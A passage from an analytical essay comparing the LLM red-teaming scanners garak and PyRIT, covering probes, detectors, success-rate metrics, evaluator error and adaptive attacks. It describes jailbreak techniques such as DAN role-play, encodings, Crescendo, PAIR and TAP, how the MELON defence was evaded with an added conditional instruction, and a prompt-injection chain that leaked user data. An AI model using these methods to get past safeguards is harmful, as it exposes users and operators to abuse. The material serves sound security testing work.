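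Contributors supply new probes for garak, as they do modules for Metasploit, and both projects' maintainers have rules for what they accept. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to add something new to the collection and not to waste computing time on what other probes already test. It treats 30 varied prompts as a reasonable minimum. Metasploit's reviewers prefer exploits that give the tester a shell, whereas garak's rules put more weight on novelty.

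The novelty rule keeps the scan from filling up with near-copies, but it also means that the totals don't measure how often a model fails in practice. Nmap's default ports come from measurements of which ports are often open, whereas a garak probe can be added because it is new, however rare the failure is in real use. If a model fails 20 of 150 probes, that doesn't mean its users will run into trouble 13 per cent of the time.

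The default scope also grows with the program. In December 2023, version 0.9.0.10 added AutoDAN, automatic web-page reports and the ability to select probes by tag, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a service that tracks Python packages. Safety also records that the developers separated payloads from probes in 2024. Metasploit similarly separates payloads from exploits, and the benefit is probably the same, since one method of attack can then carry different content. Version 0.12.0 added audio probes in July 2025 (SourceForge, 2025).

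A tester who repeats the same command after an update may therefore run a different test. To compare results from month to month, the tester should either keep the same version or name the probes explicitly, and should record both the version and the probes in either case.

### How garak recognises a failure

Determining when a language model has gone wrong is "a severely challenging open problem", according to Derczynski and colleagues. Since a run can produce thousands of answers, garak has to do this automatically.

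Keyword detectors look for particular text. The `dan` probes, for example, instruct the model to play a character called DAN ("do anything now") who has no restrictions. Their detectors search the answer for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". This check is fast and always gives the same result for the same answer. But like a virus scanner's signature, it recognises only what its author expected, so a model that plays the character without using any of the listed strings will pass.

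A related kind of detector relies on lookups, such as detecting invented software packages by checking whether their names exist in a public index like PyPI, which holds Python packages. The result can change even when the model's answer doesn't, because somebody may register the name between two runs.

Classifier detectors use machine-learning models trained to recognise one type of output, such as toxic language or misleading claims. They can catch wording that no list includes, but they make mistakes of their own. In 2024 garak also gained a detector that uses a general language model to judge outputs.

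A tester can try out a probe and its detectors without a real model by using `test.Repeat`, a dummy target that returns each prompt unchanged. If a detector reports a failure there, words in the prompt itself triggered it, and they may trigger it again when a real model quotes the prompt in a refusal.

### Reading a result line

While garak runs, it prints a row for each combination of probe and detector. In an example on NVIDIA's page, the row ends in `840/840`, which is the number of acceptable answers followed by the total number of answers, so the detector flagged none of them. At the default of five answers per prompt, this row covers 168 prompts.

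A single bad answer is enough for garak to mark a row as `FAIL`. A model with 839 acceptable answers out of 840 fails, and so does a model with none. The attack success rate, which is 0.12 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second, is therefore more informative than the label.

A model can get a perfect score on some probes because it lacks the ability they exploit, so a more capable replacement may do worse. NVIDIA's example compares two OpenAI models on the `encoding` probes, which write text in various codes and check whether the model decodes it. The older model, `text-babbage-001`, was vulnerable to only two of the codes, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model probably did better because it couldn't read most of the codes.

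The success rate in a row pools all the answers, which can hide how often an attack works for someone who keeps trying. garak's *Reporting* therefore adds a measure called hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to the same prompt is a failure. If a prompt has *n* answers and *c* of them are failures, then

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of *n*. garak averages the result over all the prompts. With five answers and one failure, hit@3 is 1 − 4/10, or 60 per cent.

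Two invented runs show why the measure is useful. Both have five prompts with five answers each, and five failures in total:

| Failures per prompt | Pooled rate | hit@1 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first run, every prompt would eventually work for an attacker who kept trying, so the operator has a general problem. In the second, one prompt worked every time and the others never did, so the operator might start by finding out what is special about that prompt. At its default settings, garak always reports hit@5, so a reader can tell the two runs apart without opening the log.

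garak also prints a 95 per cent confidence interval next to the attack success rate if it has at least 30 results. It calculates the interval by drawing many random samples from the results and working out the rate again for each. Unless garak has data on how often the detector errs, it assumes that the detector is perfect, so the interval covers only the luck of the draw.

### Reports, grades and the comparison models

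A completed run produces three files: a full log of every attempt, a shorter "hit log" of only the successful attacks, and a web page that summarises the scores. A client is most likely to see the web page, but the full log is better evidence because it contains the prompts and answers, which another person can check.

If garak can't score an answer, it leaves that answer out of the total. If it can't score any of the answers in a category, the log lists the category as 0/0. Like a `filtered` port in Nmap, 0/0 means that the test gave no result, but a reader skimming for failures could easily mistake it for a pass.

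The summary page gives two scores for each probe and detector. The absolute score is the share of answers that passed. The relative score compares that share with the results of other models, which the developers call the "bag". garak subtracts the bag's average pass rate from the target's and divides the difference by the bag's standard deviation, which measures how much the models' pass rates vary. The result is a Z-score, where zero is average and a positive score is better than average.

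Suppose the models in the bag pass a probe 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A target that passes 80 per cent of the time gets a Z-score of +1, clearly better than most, but it still fails one time in five. On an easier probe, where the bag averages 98 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a target that passes 94 per cent of the time gets −2, although it fails much less often than the first.

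garak's *Calibration* explains how the developers choose the bag:

- The models should be recent, but the developers don't change them often, because every change makes old and new scores harder to compare.
- They should cover three size ranges: 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), 11 to 99 billion, and 100 billion or more.
- No more than two should come from the same provider.
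- The developers prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are easiest to test.

Because of the last preference, the average comes mainly from open-weight models, so a commercial system may score "better than average" without being strong compared with other commercial systems. The current models are listed in `bag.md`, which is worth checking before relying on a report's relative scores.

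garak then sorts both scores into five grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The developers set the boundaries from their experience of many runs. On the relative scale, the bottom 15 per cent counts as terrible, the middle 10 per cent as average and the top 15 per cent as great. When garak combines the grades of several tests, it keeps the lowest, so that good results can't hide a serious failure. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the combined grade sensitive to the number of tests. A new probe can lower the grade and can never raise it, so a group's grade may fall after an update even if the target hasn't changed.

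garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* goes further and describes a single number for a whole run. The formula gives more weight to failures in important probes, and a lower score to models whose results vary more. A single number suits a manager who has to compare ten models. It also builds in somebody's opinion about which probes are important, and that opinion may not suit a particular application.

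### The parts of PyRIT

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, described Microsoft's tool as a framework of parts that testers can combine. Most of them have a counterpart in garak:

| PyRIT | garak | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Generator | Connects to the system under test |
| Dataset | Prompts inside a probe | Supplies the requests |
| Converter | Buff | Changes a prompt before it goes out |
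| Attack | Method inside a probe | Decides what to send, and in what order |
| Scorer | Detector | Judges the answers |
| Memory | Run log | Keeps the record |
| Scenario | Probe selection and harness | Combines the parts into a complete test |

The tools differ most in the second and fourth rows. A garak probe normally combines requests, a method and recommended detectors. PyRIT keeps these separate, so a tester can use the same request with ten methods, or the same method with a new set of requests. garak has moved in this direction too, since its newer reports can include a table that breaks down attack techniques by the attacker's aims.

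**Targets.** According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the tool connects to the major model providers and to web addresses, and it can also operate a website through an automated browser. This lets a tester attack an application that offers only a chat window. Version 0.10.0 added a target for Microsoft's Copilot assistants that uses the browser method.

**Datasets** hold either finished prompts or objectives. Microsoft's *Releases* illustrates the difference with an attacker who wants an offensive joke. The joke is the objective. A prompt might ask for it through a sad story about a grandmother who used to tell such jokes, but many other prompts could serve the same objective. Keeping the objective separate helps the scorer, because the prompt may disguise what the attacker wants. PyRIT can also load published collections by name, including HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

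PyRIT has dozens of **converters**. Some encode or misspell the text, and others hide it in invisible characters or translate each word into a different random language. One creates a picture that looks harmless on a light background but shows the attacker's content on a dark one. A tester can apply a converter to only part of a prompt, such as the words that a filter is likely to detect.

In a single-turn attack, the tool sends the model one message and scores the answer. The message may put the request into a role-play or place it after many invented examples of a model complying. In a multi-turn attack, the tool holds a conversation with the model.

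**Scorers** return either a true-or-false result or a point on a scale, and a tester can combine several true-or-false scorers into one. Many use a language model to judge the answer. An example in Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* counts an attack as successful whenever the answer is not a refusal. This rule is easy to set up, but it would also count a polite, off-topic answer as a success.

**Memory.** PyRIT stores messages, answers and scores in a database, and the tester can add labels such as the experiment's name. These records cover much of the log that NIST recommends for penetration tests. The database may also contain harmful text and any private data that the target leaked. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends an isolated environment with access controls.

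### A multi-turn attack as a loop

Multi-turn attacks typically involve three models: the target, an attacking model that writes the messages, and a judge that scores the answers. Suppose a bank has a help desk with hidden instructions, and the tester wants to know whether a customer could extract them. PyRIT's general red-teaming attack would go roughly like this:

1. The tester writes the objective, chooses the attacking model and sets a maximum number of turns.
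2. The attacking model reads the objective and writes an opening message.
3. PyRIT applies any converters, sends the message to the help desk and stores the answer.
4. The scorer compares the answer with the objective. If the answer contains the instructions, the attack has succeeded and the loop ends.
5. Otherwise PyRIT gives the answer to the attacking model, which writes another message, and the loop returns to step 3.
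6. If the conversation reaches the maximum number of turns, PyRIT records a failure.

The target's refusals help the attacking model generate its next prompt. If the help desk replies that it can't discuss its rules on refunds, that reply shows that such rules exist, and the next prompt can probe them indirectly. A static probe would send its next prepared prompt regardless of the reply.

Other attacks change how the loop chooses its next message. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the objective gradually, so each step looks small. PAIR has the attacking model repeatedly rewrite one prompt in response to the target's answers. TAP, which garak also has, follows several versions at once and drops the less promising ones.

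These conversations take more model calls than single prompts. A five-turn conversation takes 15 calls if each of the three models is called once per turn. A rate of 20 per cent in garak isn't equivalent to 20 per cent in multi-turn PyRIT attacks, because garak normally counts answers, while a multi-turn PyRIT attack gives one success or failure per conversation.

The result also depends on the attacking model. One of PyRIT's ready-made tests exists only to compare attacking models by how often they succeed. Two testers who use the same attack on the same target can get different success rates if one uses a better attacking model, so a report should name the attacking model and its version.

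### From library to scanner

Microsoft released PyRIT's predecessor, Counterfit, in 2021 to automate red teaming of classical machine-learning systems. Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit was still useful for those systems but didn't meet the company's needs for generative AI, because the principles and the possible attacks had changed. PyRIT started as a collection of one-off scripts for Microsoft's own red team. When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, the company acknowledged garak and PAIR as earlier work on the same problem.

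At first, people who wanted to use PyRIT had to write Python code. The scanner arrived in stages:

| Version or date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0.7.0 | A basic scanner, for single-turn prompts only |
| 0.8.0 | Most multi-turn attacks, still as an experimental feature |
| October 2025 | Testers describe an attack in a configuration file and need no Python |
| 0.10.0 | Microsoft rewrites large parts of PyRIT as a foundation for the `pyrit_scan` command |
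| December 2025 | Testers can choose a ready-made scenario by name |
| 1.0.0, 24 July 2026 | Microsoft renames central concepts and drops support for older scripts |
| 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | The next release |
| 1.2.1 | The current version in early December 2026 |

The October 2025 version of Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes the configuration files, and *PyRIT Scan* from December shows the first named scenarios. By May 2026, *PyRIT Scanner* called the scanner "the primary way to run security assessments". Within about two years, PyRIT's emphasis had moved from building attacks to choosing them from a list. The Python framework remains available, and PyRIT now also has a graphical interface for testing by hand.

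A scan needs a scenario, a target and some configuration. If the tester keeps the configuration in a file, the command can be short. This one, adapted from Microsoft's examples, uses the option names from before version 1.0:

```
pyrit_scan garak.encoding --target openai_chat --strategies base64 rot13
```

The command runs one scenario with two techniques, Base64 and ROT13 (which shifts each letter by 13 places). Version 1.0 renamed "strategies" to "techniques", so testers should check the current name of the last option before copying the command.

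### The ready-made scenarios

Microsoft's *Scenarios* lists ten scenarios as they stood in June 2026, shortly before version 1.0. Each has default techniques and default datasets, with a limit on how many requests it takes from each dataset:

| Scenario | What it tests | Requests by default, at most |
|---|---|---|
| `airt.rapid_response` | Seven kinds of harmful content, such as hate, violence and misinformation | 28 |
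| `adaptive.text_adaptive` | The same seven kinds, with techniques chosen during the run | 28 |
| `airt.jailbreak` | Whether jailbreak templates get past the model's refusals | 4 |
| `airt.cyber` | Willingness to write malware | 4 |
| `airt.leakage` | Leaks of training data, personal details or confidential information | 4 |
| `airt.psychosocial` | Treatment of users in a mental-health crisis | 4 |
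| `airt.scam` | Willingness to write scams, such as phishing emails | 4 |
| `foundry.red_team_agent` | Resistance to 25 techniques, from simple codes to multi-turn attacks | 4 |
| `benchmark.adversarial` | The strength of different attacking models | 8 |
| `garak.encoding` | Whether the model decodes and repeats harmful text | 6 |

Under these limits, all ten scenarios together use at most 94 requests, including repeats, while the single row in garak's example covers 168 prompts. A PyRIT scan can still be long, because it tries several techniques on many of the requests and some of those techniques involve whole conversations, but it covers a narrow range of subjects. A default run of `airt.cyber` tests at most four requests for malware, and a model that refuses all of them might well accept a different one.

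Small samples make sense for a first look, because multi-turn attacks are slow and expensive. A tester who wants firm evidence should raise the limit or supply other datasets, which PyRIT allows. Readers of a PyRIT scan report should check the number of requests before the success rate, because four requests with one conversation each can only produce rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

The default techniques can be mild too. `foundry.red_team_agent` uses only its "easy" group unless the tester selects more, though the full list includes Crescendo, PAIR and TAP. A good result at the default setting therefore doesn't show how well the target would resist a persistent attacker.

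The adaptive scenario chooses its techniques by epsilon-greedy selection. It usually takes the technique with the best record so far, and occasionally takes one at random in case another works better. It tries up to three techniques on each request. This finds successful attacks with fewer calls than trying everything, but the techniques get different numbers of trials, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

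Most scenarios also run a baseline, which sends each request to the target without any disguise, to show how much an attack technique contributes. If the target answers 7 of 28 plain requests and 9 of the same 28 in a role-play, the role-play has added little, and the operator's main problem is that the model doesn't refuse often enough. `airt.jailbreak` leaves the baseline out by default, so a tester needs to turn it on to check whether the target would have answered some of the apparent jailbreaks anyway.

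### What PyRIT took from garak

The clearest case is PyRIT's `garak.encoding` scenario, which is named after garak and "mimics the Garak encoding probe", according to Microsoft's documentation (*pyrit.scenario.garak.Encoding*). PyRIT encodes harmful text in one of 17 ways, including Base64, Morse code and Braille, and asks the target to decode it. A scorer then checks whether the original text appears in the answer. By default, PyRIT uses the same material as garak, which consists of slurs and short pieces of web code that could run in a user's browser if a website displayed the model's answer carelessly.

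According to Rubinlake's summary of Microsoft's release notes, PyRIT 1.0.0 added more techniques from garak, "such as web injection". garak's `web_injection` family looks for output that could attack the user's browser or send the conversation to an outsider. Encoding and web injection are the two confirmed examples of techniques PyRIT took from garak, and the summary's "such as" suggests there are others.

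This borrowing resembles Nessus's early reuse of Nmap's code. It suggests that garak's tests are useful outside garak, especially because the borrower is a large company with a competing tool. The evidence would be stronger if several unconnected projects had also borrowed them.

The copy is smaller than garak's original, however, because PyRIT takes at most three texts from each of the two datasets before it applies the encodings. Two testers could both report that the target passed "the garak encoding test" even if one used far more prompts than the other. Unlike a CVE number, which refers to the same flaw wherever it appears, the name of a garak test identifies only a method, so readers also need to know which tool ran it and with how many prompts.

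### Choosing between the tools

garak is the better choice for a broad check that someone will repeat. A company that updates its model every month can run the same probes each time and see which results have changed. The static probes suit this best, because they send the same prompts to every version. Five answers per prompt reduce the effect of chance, though small changes between runs may still mean nothing.

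PyRIT is better suited to questions about one application. garak's prepared prompts can't include the bank's refund rules or the names of its internal tools, because the people who wrote them didn't know about the bank. A tester who knows the application can write objectives that matter to its owner. For example, the tester can create a dummy customer with a made-up account number and have the attacking model try to get that number from the help desk. The scorer then only has to search the answers for the number, which is much more reliable than asking another model whether an answer was harmful.

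Using PyRIT takes more skill than running a scan. Rubinlake describes it as a toolkit for red-team operators and notes that the tester still has to choose objectives, targets and scorers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* also notes that PyRIT doesn't produce formal reports or model an AI agent's changing state, such as what the agent has stored or done earlier. A tester of the bank's help desk would have to write the report separately and check by other means whether an attack had altered a customer's account.

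Some teams want a scan to block a software release automatically if it finds a problem. Rubinlake advises against using PyRIT this way because PyRIT's scores can differ from run to run, and suggests nightly scans that a security engineer reviews. garak's scores can also vary when a probe adapts or a model acts as the judge. A static probe with a keyword detector is better suited to an automatic block, if the team sets a threshold and doesn't rely on the `FAIL` label, which one bad answer in 840 can trigger.

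Running both tools covers more attacks, but it doesn't make the test complete. Giskard, which makes a third scanner, warns in *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* that a clean result from several tools "still only means these attacks did not work". The tools also share some methods, such as TAP and the encodings, so matching results partly come from running the same test twice.

A tester might also use the two in sequence, running garak first to find out which kinds of attack the target handles badly, and then building PyRIT attacks of those kinds around the application's own data. If one succeeds, the tester can turn the successful messages into a new garak probe and run it after every update. The probe will show whether any fix still works against those messages, and the tester can use a new PyRIT attack to check whether different wording gets around it.

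## What a garak or PyRIT result shows

The attack success rate that garak or PyRIT reports depends on the attacks and the evaluator as well as the model, so two tests of the same model can give very different rates.

### One model, two success rates

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, sent about 5,000 prompts to four models. They used garak 0.9.0.14 and PyRIT 0.2.2, so the figures are a poor guide to the current tools, but most of the reasons for the differences still apply. These are the shares of jailbreak attempts that each tool counted as successful:

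| Model | garak | CyberSecEval | Giskard | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 51% | 57% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 47% | 18% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 49% | 8% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 45% | 10% | 7% |
| Prompts in the tool's set | 802 | 251 | 90 | 310 |

Which model did worst also depended on the tool. Cohere's Command R did worst with garak, CyberSecEval and Giskard, but second best with PyRIT. A company choosing between Command R and Mistral Small would have picked Mistral Small on garak's figures and Command R on PyRIT's.

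Part of the gap comes from differences in the attacks. garak had a ready-made collection of published jailbreaks, including the DAN prompts. PyRIT offered some of its attacks only as instructions, so Brokman and colleagues had to build those themselves. The 8 per cent therefore partly reflects how they built them, and a tester with more practice might have broken Command R more often.

The tools also measured success differently. garak's DAN detectors look for signs that the model has taken on a character. In one case the model called itself "ANTI-DAN" and promised to be cautious and safe. The researchers counted this harmless answer as a successful attack, evidently because the model had accepted the role. PyRIT used a language model to judge whether the answer met the attacker's goal, which is usually harder to achieve than getting the model to adopt a character.

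Evaluator mistakes can't explain most of the gap. Brokman and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for garak's jailbreaks on Command R and almost zero for PyRIT's. If garak had overcounted by the full 17 points, its rate would still be 56 per cent.

Some of the other differences in the study may be due to chance. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks succeeded 31 per cent of the time on Command R and 45 per cent on GPT-4o, but the set had only 20 conversations, so chance alone can move a rate by about 20 points in either direction.

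### One scan, two averages

Even a single scan can produce two very different overall rates. Brokman and colleagues sorted garak's attacks into four categories, with these results on Command R:

| Category | Prompts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 73% | 585 |
| Gradient-based (attack text that an algorithm has optimised) | 41 | 48% | 20 |
| Context and continuation (such as completing offensive text) | 2,852 | 23% | 656 |
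| Code generation (such as writing malware) | 252 | 74.3% | 187 |
| All | 3,947 | | 1,448 |

Pooling the prompts gives 1,448 successes out of 3,947, or 37 per cent. Averaging the four category rates gives 55 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and a vendor could report whichever suits its purpose.

The pooled rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the tool contains. Context and continuation prompts make up 72 per cent of the total here and have the lowest success rate. If garak had included half as many, the pooled rate would have been 44 per cent for the same model. The category average avoids this problem, but it gives 41 gradient-based prompts as much weight as 2,852 others.

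Neither average reflects how often real attackers try each kind of attack or how much damage it could do. A report that gives the rate and number of prompts for each category lets the client decide which categories matter. For example, a bank has little reason to worry about malware requests to its help desk if the main risk there is leaking account details.

### How often the evaluator is wrong

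Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 responses by hand to check the evaluators, and found errors in all four tools. The worst result for garak was a 37 per cent error rate in detecting successful attacks.

The labelled sample was easier for the evaluators to judge than the answers from a real scan would be, because the researchers left out answers that people could reasonably disagree about. It also covered only some of each tool's attacks. To represent garak's gradient-based category, the researchers labelled 60 answers to a probe that asks the model to reproduce known malware signatures. A text search can easily recognise these signatures, which may be why garak's margin of error in that category was below 1 per cent.

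**Correcting a measured rate.** An evaluator can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless answer, and both mistakes affect the rate. If *t* is the true success rate, *d* the share of successful attacks that the evaluator detects, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, then the measured rate *m* is

*m* = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

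Garak measured a 23 per cent success rate for context and continuation on Command R. If the 37 per cent error rate means that the evaluator misses 37 per cent of successful attacks, it catches 63 per cent. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of failed attacks, the true success rate is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05), or about 31 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 310 would be real successes, and the evaluator would catch about 195 of them. It would also flag about 35 of the 690 failures, for a measured total of 230.

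The 5 per cent is only an assumption, and it matters a great deal:

| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | True rate behind a measured 23% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 7% |

A tester who knows only how many successes the evaluator misses therefore can't correct the rate, or even tell whether it is too high or too low.

garak's developers now measure some of their detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they compare a detector's decisions with labelled answers, using labels from both people and language models. The results file gives the figures that the formula needs: `hit_recall` is *d*, and 1 minus `pass_recall` is *f*. In the documentation's sample entry, these work out at 90 and 25 per cent. A detector like that would flag a quarter of the answers from a model that never failed, so a measured rate of 23 per cent would be no evidence of any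 failure at all.

The sample file, dated January 2026, covers 38 evaluated detectors; according to the documentation, others have not been evaluated. The file ranks detectors by F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are failures. A detector with 80 per cent precision and 63 per cent recall has an F1 of 0.70. That counts as "good" even though the detector misses more than a third of the failures, so readers need the recall figures as well as the grade.

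Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *When Scanners Lie*. They tested only garak, using version 0.13.2 and newer models. Two of them had worked on the 2024 comparison, and both studies came from Fujitsu, so the new paper is an update rather than an independent check.

The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. garak's default evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, scored each response, as did Grok 4.1, a language model given one general set of instructions. Because both scored the same responses, any difference in scores came from the evaluators.

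The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. They disagreed on 97 per cent of answers to the `misleading` probes, which test whether a model supports false claims, but on only 1.3 per cent for `continuation`.

Because disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier decisions. It agreed with garak's evaluators 72 per cent of the time and with Grok 89 per cent of the time. garak's evaluators did better than Grok in four categories, so a model judge isn't always an improvement.

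Those percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, and two language models may make the same mistakes. To test this, one of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them. That is reassuring, but it is the judgement of one person on the team. Most of the disagreements were about encoded text, terminal codes and controversial topics, where it was unclear how much the model had to do for the attack to count as a success. Better judges won't settle these cases until somebody defines success more precisely.

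Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the evaluator. This range comes from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed as judges, so it is the most that their measured success rates could differ. The actual difference is smaller when disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Both judges are capable models, so replacing garak's keyword rules with a model would still leave the result uncertain.

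A better evaluator is cheap compared with the scan. Using Grok for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Using it only where it helped most added $1.66 and raised agreement from 72 to 88.6 per cent. The gain may be slightly smaller on new answers, because the researchers chose the categories and measured the improvement on the same data. Almost half of the text Grok had to read came from one family, `latentinjection`, which hides instructions in long documents.

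A tester without a budget for this can read a random sample of answers from each important category, including ones the evaluator passed. Reading only garak's hit log would reveal false alarms but no missed attacks.

### Why passing a fixed set proves little

garak's prepared prompts are public, so developers can train a model to refuse them. They can do so by accident too, if the prompts end up in the web text that they use for training. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a fixed set becomes a worse test over time as developers fix the problems it contains. Scores on the set keep improving, while the set represents less and less of what can go wrong. A model may have learned to refuse a particular DAN prompt and still accept a new role-play with the same purpose.

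Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much a fixed set can miss. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four methods:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text will help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that work.
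- Search keeps the most successful prompts, has a language model vary them, and repeats.
- In an online competition, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so the results don't depend on fooling an automatic judge.

Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on known prompt injections, went from 2 to 96 per cent. Other kinds of defence did little better:

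| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that an algorithm has optimised | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

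An attacker who knows how a defence works can adapt to get around it, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the model a second time and asks only for a summary of the material. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the material probably contains hidden instructions, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise. The second run then didn't repeat the tool calls, so MELON raised no alarm. A general-purpose scanner is unlikely to include a prompt like that, because the prompt works only against MELON.

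The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that a defence can let through only 1 or 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks and still fail almost every time against a determined attacker. The test was demanding, because it assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence scores. Many real attackers have neither advantage, so the study doesn't predict that 95 per cent of attacks on a working product will succeed.

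An adaptive attack included in a tool may also be too weak. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run standard methods such as GCG and TAP with little computation and without adjusting them to the defence. garak includes both methods, and PyRIT includes TAP. In garak's own 2024 experiments, the attacking model in `atkgen` was based on GPT-2, which was already five years old. It got toxic answers from GPT-4 in 2.9 per cent of cases and from GPT-3.5 in 1 per cent. These low rates probably reflect the weak attacker as much as the strength of the targets. The attacker's training data was part of the problem, because developers had used the same public collection to make their models safer.

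PyRIT's results have a similar weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance found that many established models refuse to write attacks, so the tester has to find one that will. If the model writing the attacks refuses halfway through a scan, a low success rate may reflect its refusals rather than the target's. The tester can check by reading a few of the failed conversations.

Both tools have added attacks since then. According to Cankurt's *Garak* (2026), on the review site AppSec Santa, garak 0.15.0 added GOAT, which attacks over several turns. This makes the default scan harder to pass, but GOAT still has no information about a particular application's defenses unless the tester supplies it.

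Human testers therefore remain useful. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of them shared the work and only one had to succeed in each case. But clients with a public chatbot face the same situation, since thousands of users may try to break it.

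A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If the tester can repeat a successful attack and a person confirms the result, the weakness is real. A pass shows only that the evaluator detected no success among the attacks the tester tried.

### What PyRIT can and can't test in an agent

An AI agent can do things as well as write text. The bank's help desk, for example, might be able to look up accounts and pay refunds. In June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance assessed how well PyRIT tests such systems, using a guide to agent testing that it had published earlier with OWASP's AI Exchange. Its main findings were:

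| What the tester wants to know | Whether PyRIT can test it |
|---|---|
| Will the agent accept a role with more rights than it should have? | Yes, through prompts |
| Can a conversation gradually change its goal? | Yes, with Crescendo |
| Can an attacker plant false memories? | Yes, but only as far as they show in its answers |
| Will it misuse its tools? | Partly. PyRIT scores what the model writes about its tools, but not the calls it makes |
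| Does its behaviour change over a long task? | Partly. PyRIT can hold long conversations, but doesn't detect gradual change |
| What has it stored or changed? | No |
| Can several agents cause harm together? | No |

The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80 per cent and its support for checking the whole system at 40 per cent. These look like expert ratings rather than counts, so their order matters more than the exact percentages.

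These tests simulate roles and permissions. PyRIT can send the help desk a message saying that it is now an administrator and asking for another customer's balance. Whether the bank's database would return the balance depends on access controls that PyRIT doesn't test.

Suppose the tester asks the help desk for a refund that the customer isn't owed. The answer and the payment log together can give four results:

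| What the model writes | What the payment log shows | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "I have sent your refund" | A payment | The attack worked |
| "I have sent your refund" | No payment | The model made it up, or another control stopped it |
| "I can't do that" | A payment | The attack worked, but a scorer that reads only the answer would miss it |
| "I can't do that" | No payment | The attack failed |

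A scorer that reads only the answer can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. The tester can fix this by using a dummy account and checking the log after every conversation. The Alliance also suggests connecting PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's monitoring, which takes extra programming.

Serious attacks often exploit both the model and the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack by Microsoft's red team, which develops PyRIT. The testers, who wrote their prompts by hand, first used less common languages to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. When the application ran the script, the testers could extract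 private user data. A test of the model alone might have found the first step, but the data leak depended on the application running the code.

The Alliance seems to have used an older version of PyRIT. It reports that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns and few ready-made scenarios, although Microsoft's documentation listed ten scenarios the same month. Its findings about permissions and tool calls are less out of date. According to Rubinlake, version 1.0.0, released in July, reorganised PyRIT's parts and added attack techniques, but neither change lets PyRIT detect what an agent has done.

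garak had similar limits. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it did not deal with code execution or insufficient access controls, and recommended combining it with other security tools. Version 0.15.0, which came out before the Alliance's report, added the `agent_breaker` probe to attack the tools that an agent can use. This widens what garak tests, but a tester should still confirm any hit in the application's logs. Ordinary penetration testing can cover the access controls, since the payment system should reject an unauthorised refund whoever asks for it.

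### Whether a scan can serve as a benchmark

The developers of both tools object to using red teaming as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. Derczynski and colleagues call benchmarking with garak "pointless" and argue that someone who already knows exactly which failures to look for can easily design a benchmark for them.

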